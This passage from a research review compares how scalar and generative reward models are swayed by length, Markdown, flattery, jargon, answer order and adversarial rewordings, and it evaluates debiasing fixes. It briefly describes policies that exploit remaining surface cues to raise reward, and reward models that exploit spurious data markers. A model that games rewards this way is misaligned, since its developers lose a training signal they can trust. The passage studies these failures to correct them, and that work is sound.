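Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have almost the same style pull. The Llama model does better on Hard because it is much better at recognising the correct answer, as its 95.0% on Normal already shows. The same goes for most of the improvement since the first generation. If the style pull had stayed at 1.11 and only the content pull had risen to 2.67, Hard accuracy would still have reached about 83%, or 36 of the 40 points gained. The V2 model with 26 million pairs is less swayed by style than its predecessor, but by this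 measure it is still more swayed than HelpSteer3's written-judgment models, whose style pulls were between 0.59 and 0.72. (Near 100% the calculation becomes fragile. One point less on Easy would cut the 40M model's style pull from 0.52 to about 0.34.)

It remains unexplained why Llama judges content so much better than Qwen after identical training. Llama-3.1-8B is the outlier among the base models the team tried, with an overall RM-Bench score of 92.8%. Qwen3-8B scored 82.6%, between Qwen2.5-7B at 79.6% and Gemma-2-9B at 86.1%. The ablations include a preliminary version built on Llama, so the developers may have tuned their pipeline to suit it.

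A score this high on such a difficult test could reflect overlap between the training data and the benchmark. RM-Bench takes its prompts from public collections, and the Skywork team gathered training pairs from more than 40 public sources. The team removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words with the first prompt of any benchmark item. Later they searched for shared runs of 5 to 13 words across prompts and answers, used a language model to filter out coincidental matches, and concluded that no true overlap remained. The developers ran these checks themselves, and matching runs of words can miss a reworded problem.

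Evidence from other tests is mixed. The 26-million-pair Llama model also did well outside RM-Bench, scoring 80.0% on JudgeBench and agreeing with human judgments on 81.2% of a private test set, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. But it came last in Luo and colleagues' competition between ten scalar reward models, in which Claude settled disagreements. Papers report different scores for the same model, but the differences are too small to explain a Hard score of 93.5%. For INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the Skywork team reports 54.0% and Chen and colleagues report 44.8%.

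### Subtracting length and editing neurons

Relabelling millions of pairs is expensive, so other researchers have tried to remove the bias from a finished model. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every character in the answer. A more flexible one, locally weighted regression, estimates the part of the score that varies with length and subtracts it.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, go inside the network. They ran 500 examples from RewardBench through a scalar model and recorded how strongly each neuron was active at the last token. They then looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with one of five cues: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of words that repeat the prompt. During scoring, they replace the activity of these neurons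 with its median over the 500 examples. Write m(x) for the original activity of those neurons on answer x, and m* for the medians. The comparison between two answers then changes from

r(x₁, m(x₁)) − r(x₂, m(x₂)) to r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*).

The new difference is meant to show how the answers would compare if they had equal amounts of each cue. It can do so only to the extent that the chosen neurons encode the cues and nothing else.

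The researchers tested the three corrections on two scalar models, the 2-billion-parameter GRM (not the GRAM discussed earlier) and the 7-billion-parameter FsfairX. The two right-hand columns again come from the rough calculation.

| Model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content pull | Style pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| | Length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
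| | Length regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| | Neuron editing | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| | Length regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 0.89 | −0.50 |
| | Neuron editing | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 1.02 | 1.06 |

Length regression removes nearly all of GRM's bias toward styled answers, but it overcorrects FsfairX, which then tends to score plain ones higher. FsfairX reaches 80.1% on Hard, but its Easy score falls to 59.6%. The method estimates how scores vary with length across many pooled prompts, and subtracts that effect even where a longer answer deserved its higher score.

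Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that neuron editing avoids these losses on Easy, but it also changes RM-Bench scores very little. It raises GRM's Hard score by 1.9 points and lowers FsfairX's by 0.8. The researchers suggest that the two models differ because the search selected about 21,500 neurons in GRM and only 1,900 in FsfairX. Editing had a larger effect when the researchers used the edited scores to label training data. A Llama policy trained on labels from the edited GRM won 50.1% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, up from 47.5% without editing, and its length-corrected win rate also rose. A length penalty raised the corrected rate further but lowered the plain win rate to 40.2%.

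None of the corrections made either model noticeably better at judging content. With length regression, style barely affects GRM's choices, but the model still picks the wrong answer about three times in ten. Curated data can reduce the effect of style and also teach a model to recognise correct answers, whereas a correction can at best bring Hard accuracy close to the existing Normal accuracy.

### Removing a direction from the hidden state

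Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use a simpler edit. They collect final hidden states for pairs of answers that differ in one cue, such as a concise and a padded solution to the same maths problem. The average state of the padded answers minus the average state of the concise ones, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then remove from each hidden state h whatever lies along that direction:

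h_null = h − (p·h) p.

They call this nulling. In a scalar model it amounts to changing the head, as a line of algebra shows:

w·h_null = w·h − (p·h)(w·p) = [w − (w·p) p]·h.

The correction changes only the weight vector, which now ignores p. Suppose w = (0.4, 0.4) and the first coordinate of h tracks length. A long answer with h = (2, 1) scores 1.2 and a short one with h = (1, 1) scores 0.8. After nulling, the weights are (0, 0.4) and both answers score 0.4. If the first coordinate also carried information about quality, the corrected model would lose that too.

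To test the method, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve school maths problems many times, and kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one wrong solution (184 words) to each. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution equally often whether or not it has been expanded. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance with the original solutions, but usually preferred the correct one after it was expanded.

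Several newer models had the opposite fault, sometimes rejecting a correct solution because it was long and choosing a short wrong one. The five models tested included three from the Skywork V2 series, and Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data curated to remove the preference for long answers. The V2 models still lean towards elaborate answers on RM-Bench, but the long answers there are in GPT-4o's normal detailed style, often with Markdown, while the maths solutions are deliberately padded to almost three times their length. A model could favour detailed answers and still penalise padded ones. If the padding introduced mistakes, some of the rejections would also be justified.

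Nulling narrowed the gap in both kinds of model without lowering accuracy on the concise solutions. It works for both because it removes w's component along p, whether positive or negative. A length penalty would have made the newer models worse. Nulling also reduced biases against hedged wording and towards particular answer positions, with no significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. It had much less effect on preferences for flattery and for the writing style of particular language models, which a single direction doesn't seem to capture.

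### When one bias replaces another

Removing one surface cue can leave a reward model, or a policy trained on its scores, relying on another. These cues tend to occur together. In HelpSteer3, for example, preferred answers are longer and also contain more headings, bold text and lists. If a correction removes the reward for length, a policy can still raise its score through formatting. Fein and colleagues, citing earlier work by Lamparth, say one reason some biases resist simple fixes is that cues correlate with quality and with each other, so correcting for one cue may redirect the bias instead of removing it.

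In an experiment by Shinoda and colleagues, correcting for length may have slightly increased the use of exclamation marks. They used GRM's scores to choose training pairs for Gemma 2, then examined its answers to the MT-Bench questions. With the uncorrected scores, answers averaged 1,538 in length and 0.50 exclamation marks. A length penalty cut the length to 1,194 but raised exclamation marks to 0.66, and length regression raised them to 0.62. Neuron editing, which targets exclamation marks as well as length, left them at 0.49.

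This evidence is thin. MT-Bench has 80 questions with two turns each, so the largest increase amounts to about 26 exclamation marks over 160 answers, and a few answers with many exclamation marks could account for it. FsfairX showed no such increase. In the training pairs, the penalty actually weakened the preference for exclamation marks. When the two answers in a pair differed in exclamation marks, the uncorrected GRM preferred the one with more of them 67.6% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the penalised version. Perhaps exclamation marks became relatively more useful to the policy once length stopped predicting the label, but the increase may also be chance.

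Neither paper tests its corrections on a generative model, so their results can't show whether biases replace one another there too. The algebra of nulling extends to verdict-token models because their score is also a linear function of the last hidden state, with U_Yes − U_No in place of w. A written-judgment model is harder to correct this way. It may write that the longer answer is "more thorough" before it reaches its verdict, and editing the last hidden state at that point would not change that sentence. A developer would have to intervene while the model writes, or change the labels that its critiques are trained to match.

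### Data against design

A rough comparison suggests that the choice of data had more than twice the effect of the choice of design in these experiments. With the same base model and scalar design, changing the HelpSteer3 subset moved style pull from 0.24 to 1.33. Switching from a scalar to a written-judgment model on the same pairs moved it by at most 0.4, and did not always lower it, even though the base model changed as well.

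Written judgments still contributed to the scalar models' success, because the Skywork team used generative judges to label its data. These included reasoning models and, in the final stage, models that could search the web. The labels reflected much of this written judgment, and a linear head could learn from them without writing anything. The scalar model trained on the 26 million pairs scored 92.8% on RM-Bench, while a panel combining all of the judges scored 89.0% when tested directly.

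On JudgeBench, however, the panel beat even the 40M model, by 87.8% to 83.4%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 86.2% at its highest setting. It led the 40M model by a wide margin in reasoning and coding but trailed it by 12 points on knowledge questions. Better labels can teach a scalar model which answers tend to be right, but a model that can write out the steps still has an advantage on new problems that require step-by-step work.

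## Which other surface cues fool each kind?

RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown. A reward model unaffected by both could still prefer an answer because it flatters the user, uses needless jargon or comes first in the pair. Researchers have tested scalar models on many of these cues. Most of the evidence on generative scoring, however, comes from prompted judges, which are general-purpose chat models instructed to compare answers but not trained as reward models. Results from these judges may not carry over to trained generative models.

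### Flattery, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people and reward models on five exaggerated features. For each test pair, GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote the answer to add one feature, such as jargon, and then rewrote that version to remove it. Rewriting can change other things too, so the test compares the two rewritten versions, which should both contain any side effects.

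Each feature had 100 questions. For flattery, the questions stated an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they concerned research on language processing, where a specific answer should clearly be better. Three people judged each pair, and the majority view counted. (For vagueness, the three were the researchers themselves.)

The table shows how often, in per cent, people and four scalar models trained on Skywork data chose the version with the added feature. The last two columns show the changes after retraining, in percentage points.

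| Added feature | People chose it | Scalar models chose it | Change in models' choices | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | about 90 | 89.5 | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Flattery | about 50 | slightly below people | −7.9 | +3.8 |
| Length | 33.7 | 60.1 | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Jargon | 20.9 | 47.5 | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Vagueness | far below the models | about 61 | −29.8 | −22.7 |

The scalar models chose jargon 47.5% of the time, which is close to even but more than twice the 21% rate for people. They chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but not on the same questions, and they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. Two judges who each picked the flattering answer at random half the time would disagree on 50%.

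The three prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time, much more often than the scalar models did on these pairs. Their preferences on length and vagueness also differed sharply from people's. But the judges were told to give a verdict first and a brief justification afterwards, so the written reasons couldn't affect the choice. Bharadwaj and colleagues also don't report swapping the order of the answers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a model trained to write its reasons before judging.

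The pairs don't isolate each feature perfectly. In the paper's example of vagueness, the vague answer is a list of eight topics with headings, while the specific one is in prose, so some of the apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for lists. In its example of length, the longer answer about exercise mentions cortisol and 30-minute sessions, which the shorter one leaves out.

To retrain the scalar models, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer showed the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. Training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature changed the models' choices considerably but barely affected their RewardBench scores. Agreement with human judgment improved by clearly more than sampling error only for jargon and vagueness. For lists and flattery, the models already chose the feature no more often than people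 did, so making them choose it less often could not bring them closer to human judgment overall.

Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also worked, but it lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9 points. The experiment didn't include a generative model, though the method doesn't depend on a scalar head, since generative models learn from preference pairs too.

### Why one answer may not reveal flattery

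An answer that agrees with the user may be flattering or simply correct. To tell which, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, have a language model compare the answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the substance differs, the original answer was probably following the user's opinion. An ordinary scalar or generative reward model is given only one version of the prompt, so it can't make this comparison.

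In their hybrid reward model, language-model judges rate each answer on up to 89 criteria, and a linear formula adds up the ratings, using weights fitted to rankings that language models produced. The fitted formula still rewarded sycophancy, but because each criterion was rated separately, the bias was visible as a weight that the researchers could then change by hand.

Another experiment deliberately used preference labels with a gender bias. Standard reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the criteria-based formula reproduced much less of it. This supports restricting what a reward model can learn from its labels, but it doesn't show that generative scoring is safer in general, because the judges were prompted models and the final score was a weighted sum.

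### Paraphrases, typos and misleading formats

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested trained scalar and generative reward models on altered versions of RewardBench. The 28 kinds of change should not affect which answer is better, and include paraphrases, typos, extra spaces around punctuation and irrelevant text. One of the more adversarial changes adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct code and "# good" after every line of the wrong code.

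Another change exploits a flaw in RewardBench's maths questions. The correct solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one always puts it under the heading "# Answer". A reward model could therefore do well by recognising the box. Swapping the two formats reduced accuracy in one case from more than 95% to 73%, although the mathematics had not changed.

The test included seven scalar models and three verdict-token models, which read two answers and output "A" or "B". Both designs lost accuracy, as did both small and large models, so giving a verdict as a token doesn't make a model immune to rewording. These were leading models with different training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of design. Razin and colleagues used the same data and base models for both designs and found almost no difference between them on paraphrased and translated answers.

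In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) take a less favourable view of scalar models. They conclude that many reward models, especially scalar ones, struggle with unfamiliar questions and formats of reasoning. This conclusion concerns multi-step reasoning tasks, where a written-judgment model can also check the steps.

Wu and colleagues also trained a scalar model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. This regularised model became more stable under other changes too, even though its extra training used only paraphrases. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of a standard model:

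| RewardBench category | Original, standard | Original, regularised | Altered, standard | Altered, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Chat-Hard | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

In chat, the standard model's accuracy fell 15.3 points when the inputs changed, while the regularised model's fell only 7.9. But the regularised model was less accurate on the original inputs in all four categories, and a model can show a smaller drop simply because it had less accuracy to lose. In safety, the regularised model was also less accurate on the altered inputs.

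Training on paraphrases or jargon requires knowing which changes to guard against. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this requirement. They use a language model to name the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and then to rewrite answers so that one of those qualities improves or worsens. The reward model learns from these pairs what should affect its score. To train it to ignore irrelevant features, the researchers also attach two existing answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. Two answers about exercise are equally useless as replies to a question about tax, so any difference in their scores must come from something irrelevant, such as form.

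The method improved average RewardBench accuracy by up to 5.4 points, with the largest gains in safety and reasoning. It needs only a probability that one answer beats the other, so developers could use it with either a scalar model or one that reads both answers together.

### How Reward Auditor tests for weaknesses

A model can become less sure of the better answer without changing its choice, and accuracy misses this. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, therefore measure confidence. For a scalar model, this is M, the Bradley–Terry probability of the better answer. The researchers calculate M for each pair before a change and M′ after it. The difference, ΔM = M − M′, is positive when confidence has fallen. They then calculate an effect size,

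e = mean(ΔM) / standard deviation(ΔM).

If confidence falls by 0.10 on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, the effect size is 0.5.

To check whether the fall could be chance, the researchers use a paired permutation test. If the change had no systematic effect, each pair's confidence would be as likely to rise as to fall. The test therefore flips the sign of each ΔM at random, recalculates the test statistic (the effect size multiplied by the square root of the number of pairs), and repeats this many times. If c of B random versions produce a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

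p = (c + 1)/(B + 1).

With 9 such results in 999 repetitions, p is 10/1,000, or 0.01. This procedure doesn't assume that the data are normally distributed, and the researchers' checks showed that they often weren't. The researchers also describe a correction for multiple tests, since testing each model on ten changes would otherwise produce some false alarms.

Five of the ten changes affect the prompt and five affect the answers. The researchers applied them to RM-Bench and tested 21 scalar models, two implicit models and three prompted judges. The table averages the paper's effect sizes for individual models on the chat questions. The number in brackets is how many models showed a statistically significant loss of confidence.

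| Change | 21 scalar models | 2 implicit models | 3 prompted judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks in the prompt | 0.06 (2) | −0.05 (0) | −0.04 (0) |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.03 (3) | −0.01 (0) | 0.03 (0) |
| Irrelevant username | 0.19 (11) | −0.13 (0) | 0.02 (1) |
| Irrelevant web link | 0.21 (12) | −0.12 (0) | 0.08 (1) |
| Typos | 0.18 (11) | 0.05 (0) | −0.09 (0) |
| Longer answers | −0.02 (2) | 0.43 (1) | 0.10 (1) |
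| Markdown | 0.05 (6) | 0.49 (1) | 0.19 (2) |
| Synonyms | 0.28 (17) | 0.11 (1) | 0.05 (2) |
| Translation | 0.43 (18) | 0.19 (1) | 0.20 (3) |
| Translation, extra length and Markdown | 0.16 (10) | 0.35 (1) | −0.06 (0) |

Irrelevant links and typos significantly reduced the confidence of about half the scalar models but had little effect on the judges. Translation reduced the confidence of almost every scalar model and all three judges. Of the two implicit models, SOLAR and a Tülu model, only SOLAR had significant losses. SOLAR also tended to prefer plainer answers on RM-Bench.

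Unlike the scalar models, the judges were instructed to ignore style, formatting, language, length and order, and to explain their choice before giving a verdict. Even so, adding Markdown to the answers lowered the confidence of two of the three judges. The judges included models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, whereas most of the scalar models had 8 billion or fewer, so size may also explain some of the difference.

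### What the effect sizes leave out

The test flags only falls in confidence, so a model can respond strongly to form and still look safe on these two rows. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's confidence in the better answer rose with longer answers (effect size −0.38) and with Markdown (−0.49). The model passes, although both shifts are larger in magnitude than many that the test flags.

Effect size measures how consistent a change is as well as how large it is. Suppose one model's confidence falls by about 0.05 on every pair, with a standard deviation of 0.05, giving an effect size of 1. If a judge instead goes from certain and right to certain and wrong on a tenth of its verdicts, its average fall is twice as large, at 0.10, but the standard deviation is 0.30, so the effect size is only 0.33. A model that commits to a verdict in writing may behave more like the second case. Zang and colleagues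 acknowledge that their method is less suited to judges that give all-or-nothing verdicts.

The researchers take the results for synonyms and translation as a sign that reward models rely more on particular words than on meaning. Damaged test pairs could also contribute to these results. In RM-Bench's chat questions, the wrong answer may differ from the correct one by a single technical term, as in the Schrödinger's cat example. A loose synonym or translation could blur that difference, which would make lower confidence reasonable.

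To test whether the measure is useful in practice, the researchers trained two policies with each of ten reward models, five with low risk and five with high risk. The first policy trained on ordinary prompts, and the second in an environment with the same kinds of noise and style changes. The higher a reward model's risk, the less often its second policy beat its first, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The change in the reward model's accuracy had a much weaker correlation, at −0.26. Ten models is a small sample, and choosing them from the two ends of the scale makes a strong correlation easier to find.

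### The order of the answers

A pairwise model's verdict can depend on which of the two answers comes first. Order can't affect a model that judges one answer at a time, whether scalar or generative, though a generative model's written judgments can vary randomly.

A simple model shows when this happens. Let d be the preference for answer 1 over answer 2 in log-odds, based on their text, and let b be an extra pull towards whichever answer comes first. The log-odds in favour of answer 1 are then

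d + b when answer 1 comes first, and d − b when it comes second.

If the preference based on the text (d) is 0.5 and the pull of position (b) is 0.8, then d + b is 1.3 and d − b is −0.3, so the model picks answer 1 in one order and answer 2 in the other. The verdict changes whenever the pull of position is stronger than the preference based on the text, which makes close pairs the most vulnerable.

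Models trained to write judgments do show this bias. RewardAnything-8B showed it on 17% of JudgeBench pairs. Those pairs are difficult, so d is probably small, and the rate may be lower on ordinary pairs.

The usual remedy is to judge both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of judgments. In the example, the average of 1.3 and −0.3 is 0.5, the original d. The position bias cancels exactly only if it is equally strong in both orders.

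Written verdicts are harder to combine because they may give no measure of confidence. If the model picks a different answer in each order, the result is a tie. Judging both orders and breaking ties with a coin toss makes the verdict fairer, but the expected accuracy is the same as for a single judgment in random order. Sampling more judgments in the same order doesn't remove the bias, because the same answer comes first in every sample.

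Judging answers one at a time avoids the order problem, but other surface cues can still fool a model. Generative verifiers have accepted nearly empty answers that open with what looks like reasoning. Retraining has reduced this error.

### The evidence for each cue

The first three columns below cover trained reward models, and the last covers prompted judges. A dash means no study discussed in this section measured that combination.

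| Cue | Scalar | Verdict-token | Written-judgment | Prompted judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Measured: chosen about as often as by people, but on different questions | — | — | Measured: chosen far more often than by people |
| Jargon | Measured: chosen more often than by people | — | — | Measured: closer to people than on length or vagueness |
| Vagueness | Measured: chosen more often than by people | — | — | Measured: chosen more often than by people |
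| Paraphrase or synonyms | Measured: most models lose accuracy or confidence | Measured: similar to scalar models with the same training | — | Measured: two of three lose confidence |
| Translation | Measured: most models lose accuracy or confidence | Measured: similar to scalar models with the same training | — | Measured: all three lose confidence |
| Typos and irrelevant text in the prompt | Measured: about half lose confidence | Measured only among other changes: accuracy falls overall | — | Measured: little effect |
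| Order, judging one answer at a time | No effect, by construction | No effect, by construction | No effect, by construction, apart from sampling variation | — |
| Order, judging two answers together | — | Possible by construction; rate not measured | Measured: 17% of verdicts changed for one model | — |

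## Do the gains hold across domains?

When NVIDIA trained scalar and generative reward models on the same preference pairs, the generative models gained in maths and code but not in chat. An overall score can hide a domain where scalar models do better. A model can also do well in every domain its training data covered but fail in one it left out. Different experiments address these two problems.

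### A lead that comes from maths

RM-R1 is a family of pairwise written-judgment models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, that Chen and colleagues report. The first five score columns are from RM-Bench, and the last is from RMB, a broader benchmark with 37 scenarios on helpfulness and 12 on harmlessness.

| Model | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Average | RMB |
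|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 | 69.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scalar) | 66.3 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 94.8 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-7B | 66.6 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 92.6 | 70.2 | 66.4 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 64.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 | 85.3 | 72.4 | 55.1 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | 75.3 | 80.2 | 66.8 | 93.9 | 79.1 | 73.0 |
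| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 | 83.9 | 69.8 |

The Skywork model and the distilled 7B model are close in size. The distilled model leads by 23.3 points in maths and 1.7 in code, but trails by 5.5 in chat and 10.4 in safety. Excluding maths, the distilled model averages 68.5% and the Skywork model 73.2%. On RMB, the distilled model trails by 14 points.

The starting model explains much of this profile. The Instruct models began as ordinary Qwen chat models, while the distilled ones began as Qwen models that had already learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's output. At all three sizes, the distilled model scores 12 to 17 points higher than the Instruct model in maths and 1 to 4 points lower in chat. The Instruct 7B model also writes before it judges, but it scores only 67.0% in maths, below the 71.4% scored by InternLM2-7B-Reward, a scalar model of the same size.

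The larger models do better in nearly every domain. In chat, both 32B models beat every scalar model in the paper's comparison, the best of which scored 71.3%, but most of those scalar models are much smaller. NVIDIA's scalar models, trained on HelpSteer3, scored between 73.6% and 86.2% in chat.

Training data may also have weakened some scalar models in maths. Chen and colleagues found that one part of the Skywork collection, about 30% of the total and mainly maths and code, had a stray formatting marker in every rejected answer and in no chosen answer. A model could rank those pairs correctly by spotting the marker, without judging any maths. The RM-R1 team removed the pairs before training, but a scalar model trained on them could do poorly in maths for a reason unrelated to its linear head.

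### What a judge can recompute

The Instruct models follow a prompt that treats maths and conversation differently. The model first labels the request as "reasoning" or "chat". For reasoning, it solves the problem itself, then compares the two answers with its own solution. For chat, it writes criteria, gives each a weight, justifies the weights and judges the answers against the criteria.

In maths, the model can solve the problem itself and compare results instead of judging quality. If it gets 34 and one answer concludes with 42, the layout of that answer hardly matters. Code is less straightforward, because two correct programs can look completely different and the model can't run either of them. It has to trace what each would do, which may be why the 7B models gain so little on code.

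Conversational answers often contain nothing to recompute. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The first answer is a bare list of eleven symptoms, and the second explains seven at greater length. A model trained by reinforcement learning alone gave the most weight to relevance and picked the first for its broad, orderly list. RM-R1 gave the most weight to accuracy and picked the second, partly because it judged "vision loss" untypical of the disease. That objection is debatable, since sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, and writing it out didn't help the model check it. RM-R1 also chose the longer answer, so the example doesn't show resistance to length.

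A comparison within the RM-R1 project complicates this explanation. Chen and colleagues trained the 32B Instruct model either to give only a verdict or to reason before giving one. On the full training set, reasoning added 0.5 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. With about 9,000 training pairs, the gains were 0.2, 1.5 and 5.1. In both cases, the gain was largest on RMB, the benchmark of everyday requests, where a judge can recompute the least.

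The source of the written reasons may explain this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first versions, but about a quarter reached the wrong verdict, mostly on harder chat pairs, so OpenAI's o3 rewrote those, given the correct verdicts. The RM-R1 models could therefore learn from stronger models how to judge a conversation, whereas NVIDIA describes no such teaching for its written-judgment models. *Think-RM*, which also used a stronger teacher, found a gain in chat too. Writing out reasons still seems to matter. When the RM-R1 team took a model that had learned from these reasons and trained it to give only verdicts, it scored 65.4% on RMB, no better than a model that had never seen the reasons.

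### Hard comparisons in chat

A model can resist style well and still have a low average chat score. Chen and colleagues report Hard accuracy only as an average over the four domains, but we can use their figures to roughly bound Hard accuracy in chat.

The distilled 7B model's four domain scores add up to 289.4. Its overall Hard score is 68.1%, so its four Hard scores must add up to 4 × 68.1 = 272.4. The difference is 17.0 points, which is the total amount by which Hard accuracy falls below the domain averages. Suppose that Hard accuracy is no higher than average in any domain, as we would expect from a model that doesn't favour plain answers. Chat can then account for at most the full 17.0 points, so Hard accuracy in chat must be at least

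64.0 − 17.0 = 47.0%.

The Skywork model scored 33.9% on Hard chat comparisons, so the distilled model would be at least 13 points better there, despite being 5.5 points worse in chat overall. On Easy and Normal chat comparisons, the distilled model would average at most 72.5%, against 87.4% for the Skywork model. If the distilled model differed only in being less swayed by style, its chat average should have been higher, so it is probably also worse at spotting the planted factual errors.

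The assumption could be wrong, since some models favour plain answers in one domain and elaborate ones in another. But the distilled model's Hard chat score would fall to Skywork's level only if its Hard scores in the other three domains exceeded their averages by a total of 13 points. The same calculation gives at least 45.5% for the distilled 32B model but only 24.6% for the Instruct 7B model, a figure too low to be informative.

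### The early claim of better generalisation

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) tested whether the advantage holds outside the training data. They trained every model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs, then tested each on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and on RewardBench. The generative models' scores come from a majority vote over 32 samples.

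To train the written-judgment model, the researchers had it judge each pair several times. Judgments that reached the labelled verdict became preferred examples, those that reached the wrong one became rejected examples, and the model learned from these pairs through DPO. The results are in per cent:

| Model | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, verdict only | 52.3 | 60.6 |
| Untrained, reasons first | 67.8 | 75.2 or 77.8 |
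| Trained, verdict only | about 73–74 | 78.9 |
| Trained, reasons first | 73.9 | 81.9 |

(The paper gives two figures for the untrained model on RewardBench.)

The scalar model matched both trained generative models on UltraFeedback but scored below them on RewardBench. Writing reasons added 3 points on RewardBench, mostly from safety, where the written-judgment model scored 91.0% and the best model without written reasons scored 81.8%. In the other categories, the verdict-token model did about as well as the written-judgment model.

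NVIDIA's comparison shows no such gain in safety, but its scalar models already scored above 90% on the safety part of RM-Bench, which left little room for improvement. UltraFeedback consists of general instructions, so a model trained on it may have to rely on what it learned earlier about harmful requests. Writing out reasons could help the model use that knowledge.

The 32 votes also contributed to the score. Mahan and colleagues report that voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench. If that figure applies to the trained written-judgment model, it would score about 78.1% with a single judgment, slightly below the model that writes nothing.

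The difference was much larger when the researchers trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of maths, code and logic. On held-out pairs from that dataset, the scalar model scored about 94% and the written-judgment model 90.2%. But on RewardBench's reasoning questions, the scalar model scored below chance, while the verdict-token model scored 70.8% and the written-judgment model 87.2%. Voting added only about 5 points here, so it can't explain the written-judgment model's lead.

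A model that scores below chance prefers wrong answers fairly consistently, so the scalar model may have learned a cue that favoured wrong answers on RewardBench. One possible cue is format, since RewardBench's correct and incorrect maths solutions present their final answers differently. Mahan and colleagues don't identify the cue.

Part of the written-judgment model's advantage came from keeping abilities it already had. On RewardBench's other categories, the untrained model scored 78.0% when it wrote reasons, and training on UltraInteract lowered that to 75.0%, a much smaller drop than the scalar model's. On reasoning questions, training raised the written-judgment model's accuracy from 76.6% to 87.2%, so it also learned something that carried over to new problems.

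The verdict token may have contributed too, since the verdict-token model also beat the scalar one. Razin and colleagues found a smaller advantage on chat and code than on maths, and almost none on paraphrases or translations into French and Spanish.

But written reasons don't guarantee better generalisation. In another version, the researchers told a model which answer was better, asked it to explain why, and trained the judge to imitate those explanations. This judge matched the best written-judgment model on the training dataset but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. The researchers suggest that the explanations differed too much from what the judge would have written itself, so it had little it could use when a question was new.

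Another experiment shows why testing on familiar data isn't enough. The researchers first trained a judge on reasons written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, then on reasons the judge wrote itself. Over three rounds, its accuracy on UltraFeedback barely changed, from 70.5% to 69.6%, but its accuracy on RewardBench fell from 77.1% to 63.4%.

### When training in one domain harms another

A general-purpose judge has to learn several domains at once, and these can interfere. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, trained 7-billion-parameter written-judgment models on maths, code and safety pairs and measured how each addition to the training mix affected the others. These are the RewardBench scores, in per cent, for models built on a distilled DeepSeek model:

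| Training data | Safety | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| Maths | 68.9 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
| Maths and code | 68.0 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Maths, code and safety | 82.2 | 92.6 | 93.8 |

Maths training improved code scores by almost 5 points but lowered safety scores by 3. Adding the other two domains to the training then erased nearly 4 of the 10 points gained in maths.

The researchers explain this with gradients, the directions in which training changes the model's weights. Let g_e be the gradient of the loss L_e in domain e, λ_e that domain's weight in the mix and η the learning rate. One training step changes the loss by approximately

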